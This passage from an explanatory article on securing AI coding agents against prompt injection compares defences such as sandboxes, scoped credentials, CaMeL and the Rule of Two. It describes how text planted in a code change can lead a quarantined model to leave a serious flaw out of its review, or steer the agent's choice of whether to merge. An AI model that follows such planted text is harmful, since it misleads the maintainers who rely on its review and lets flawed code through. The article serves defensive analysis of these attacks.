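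An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. For example, one that only reads public issues and edits public code can still introduce a flaw into a program. An ordinary coding session has all three properties, so under the rule most developers still have to rely on manual approval, despite its weaknesses.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering. Companies expect that somebody will eventually deceive a customer service employee, so they cap the refunds the employee can give. OpenAI wants designers to limit the effect of deceiving an agent in the same way. In its own products, when an assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. The guidance describes no test of how often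 this check fails.

A simpler option is to build agents that can do only one kind of task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere recommend designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. OpenAI's repaired Codex issue workflow is an example, because the model that now suggests labels has no command tools.

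### Why a distorted review gets through

These measures do much more against commands and leaks than against a misleading review.

| Measure | Running commands | Leaking data | Distorting a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit what a command can change in other services | Limit what the agent can read and where it can post | No effect |
| Sandbox with network limits | Contains commands that run inside it | Blocks unapproved destinations, but not misuse of approved ones | No effect |
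| Instruction files from an approved branch, with owner review | Closes one route | Closes one route | Closes one route, but text in the change itself remains |
| Pinned add-ons with a content check | Stops unreviewed code | Stops unreviewed code | Stops unreviewed instructions |
| SkillDetonate | Detects forbidden writes and untrusted programs during the test | Detects marked data leaving during the test | Has nothing to detect |
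| CaMeL | Keeps planted text from adding actions to the plan | Policies can block forbidden transfers | The quarantined model can still give a wrong verdict |
| Rule of Two | Depends on which property the agent lacks | Prevents it if the agent lacks private data or a way out | No effect on a reviewer that reads strangers' code and posts comments |

An AI code reviewer needs permission only to read the change and post a comment. Those permissions are enough for an attacker who wants it to overlook a flaw, because the harm is a warning missing from its comment.

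CaMeL makes the difficulty easy to see. The privileged model plans to fetch the change, have the quarantined model list its flaws, and post the list. Text planted in the change persuades the quarantined model to leave out the serious flaw. Let $v$ be the honest list and $v'$ the distorted one. Both are text from the same source for the same readers, so for any policy $S$ that looks only at the tool and the labels,

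$S(\text{post}, v) = S(\text{post}, v')$.

A policy could also inspect the wording, but to notice that a finding is missing it would have to review the code itself.

The distortion can also change what the agent does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which untrusted content can't add a step to the plan but influences which of the planned alternatives the agent takes. If the plan is to merge when the quarantined model finds no flaws and to request changes otherwise, the planted text determines whether the code is merged. The guarantee about control of the plan still holds, because each step was in the plan. A policy that requires a person to approve every merge would stop this, but merging would no longer be automatic.

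Projects can rely less on the agent's verdict. A static analyser can run as a separate job and send its alerts straight to the maintainers, so that text which misleads the agent can't suppress them. The analyser will catch only the kinds of flaw it has rules for. To find other flaws, a maintainer has to read the diff even when the agent reports no problems, so the AI reviewer saves less time.
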